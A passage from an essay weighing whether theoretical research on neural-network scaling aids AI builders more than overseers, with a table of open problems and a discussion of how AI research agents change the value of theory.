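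A delay is worth these drawbacks only if other people won't find the result soon. In scaling research, others have often already found it. Maloney, Roberts and Sully derived balanced growth of parameters and data months after the Chinchilla team had measured it, and the optimizer AdEMAMix had come close to ADANA's schedule by rule of thumb. Withholding either theory would have caused little delay. μP is a better candidate for withholding, since builders had struggled for years with the problem it addresses.

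How much a theory adds to the danger also depends on whether builders need it. Murfet compares it to thermodynamics, which nobody needed to build steam engines but engineers probably did need to build rockets. He thinks research on theory is probably harmful if trial and error will stall before AI matches human abilities across the board, because theory might then supply the missing step. If trial and error is enough, theory adds less to the danger and might be essential for alignment. Murfet believes that builders already know enough to reach that level, but not enough to do it safely, and concludes that researchers have to take some risks. MIRI agreed that the danger would be smaller if powerful AI was close, but was unwilling to adopt a policy that was safe only in that case.

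Builders have made most of their known gains in scaling through fits and experiments, which supports Murfet's premise that they don't need theory. But his conclusion also requires the theory to help with alignment, and theories of average loss haven't yet been shown to do that.

A researcher who wants neither to publish everything nor to work in secret can choose questions whose answers would help overseers more than builders. In some areas of AI safety, researchers can check this by experiment. Someone who trains a model to notice unfamiliar inputs can measure whether its ordinary accuracy also rose, and prefer methods that improve only the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The check doesn't work for scaling theory, because loss is the standard measure of general performance, and a method that lowers it at fixed compute has improved capabilities by definition. Scaling researchers therefore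 have to judge who would benefit from an answer when they pick the question. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, and the table gives a judgement of who would gain from solving four of them.

| Open problem | Likely gain for builders | Likely gain for overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Predict scaling exponents in advance | Guidance on which data and designs raise them | Better forecasts of average loss |
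| Explain what makes a good optimizer | Faster training | Little |
| Define the features that networks learn | Uncertain, perhaps better designs | Firmer grounds for inspecting a model |
| Establish how far different models learn similar representations | Little | Findings about one model could carry over to others |

By this measure, predicting exponents is one of the less attractive problems for someone concerned mainly with safety. Predicting which skills a model will learn next isn't in the table but would rank higher, because it would warn of particular dangers. It would also help builders choose their training data. A researcher could reduce that help to builders by studying only the skills that matter for safety, such as attacking computer networks.

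### When experiments become cheap

AI laboratories reported in 2026 that their models were doing a growing share of research. The change has also reached smaller companies. According to the Imbue podcast, Albrecht runs about 100 AI agents in parallel. Nobody seems to have studied how this changes the value of theory, so the effect can only be inferred.

Some theory should matter less if agents can run large searches. Finding μP by trial and error could have meant testing 81 combinations of settings, each with seven learning rates at three widths, for a total of 1,701 small runs. Few researchers would have had the patience for that without a theory to narrow the search, but a group of agents could do it as routine work. Fitted rules for learning rates and other settings should become more common for the same reason.

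Other theory could matter more. Agents save labour, but they don't reduce the number of operations in a training run, so trying many designs at full size will remain too expensive. A laboratory with thousands of results from small models will still have to decide which will hold in a model a thousand times larger. Explanations help most with that decision, and agents could turn a new one into working code and test it within days. An explanation with practical consequences would then be riskier to publish than it was in 2018, because others could use it sooner.

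AI systems might also work out the explanations themselves, but Simon and colleagues still see a reason for people to continue the research. Unless we are willing to let AI systems police themselves, people have to be able to check them, and a theory that humans can follow gives them, in the paper's words, "a foot in the door". This reason applies more strongly to a theory of what models learn than to a formula for how fast their loss falls.
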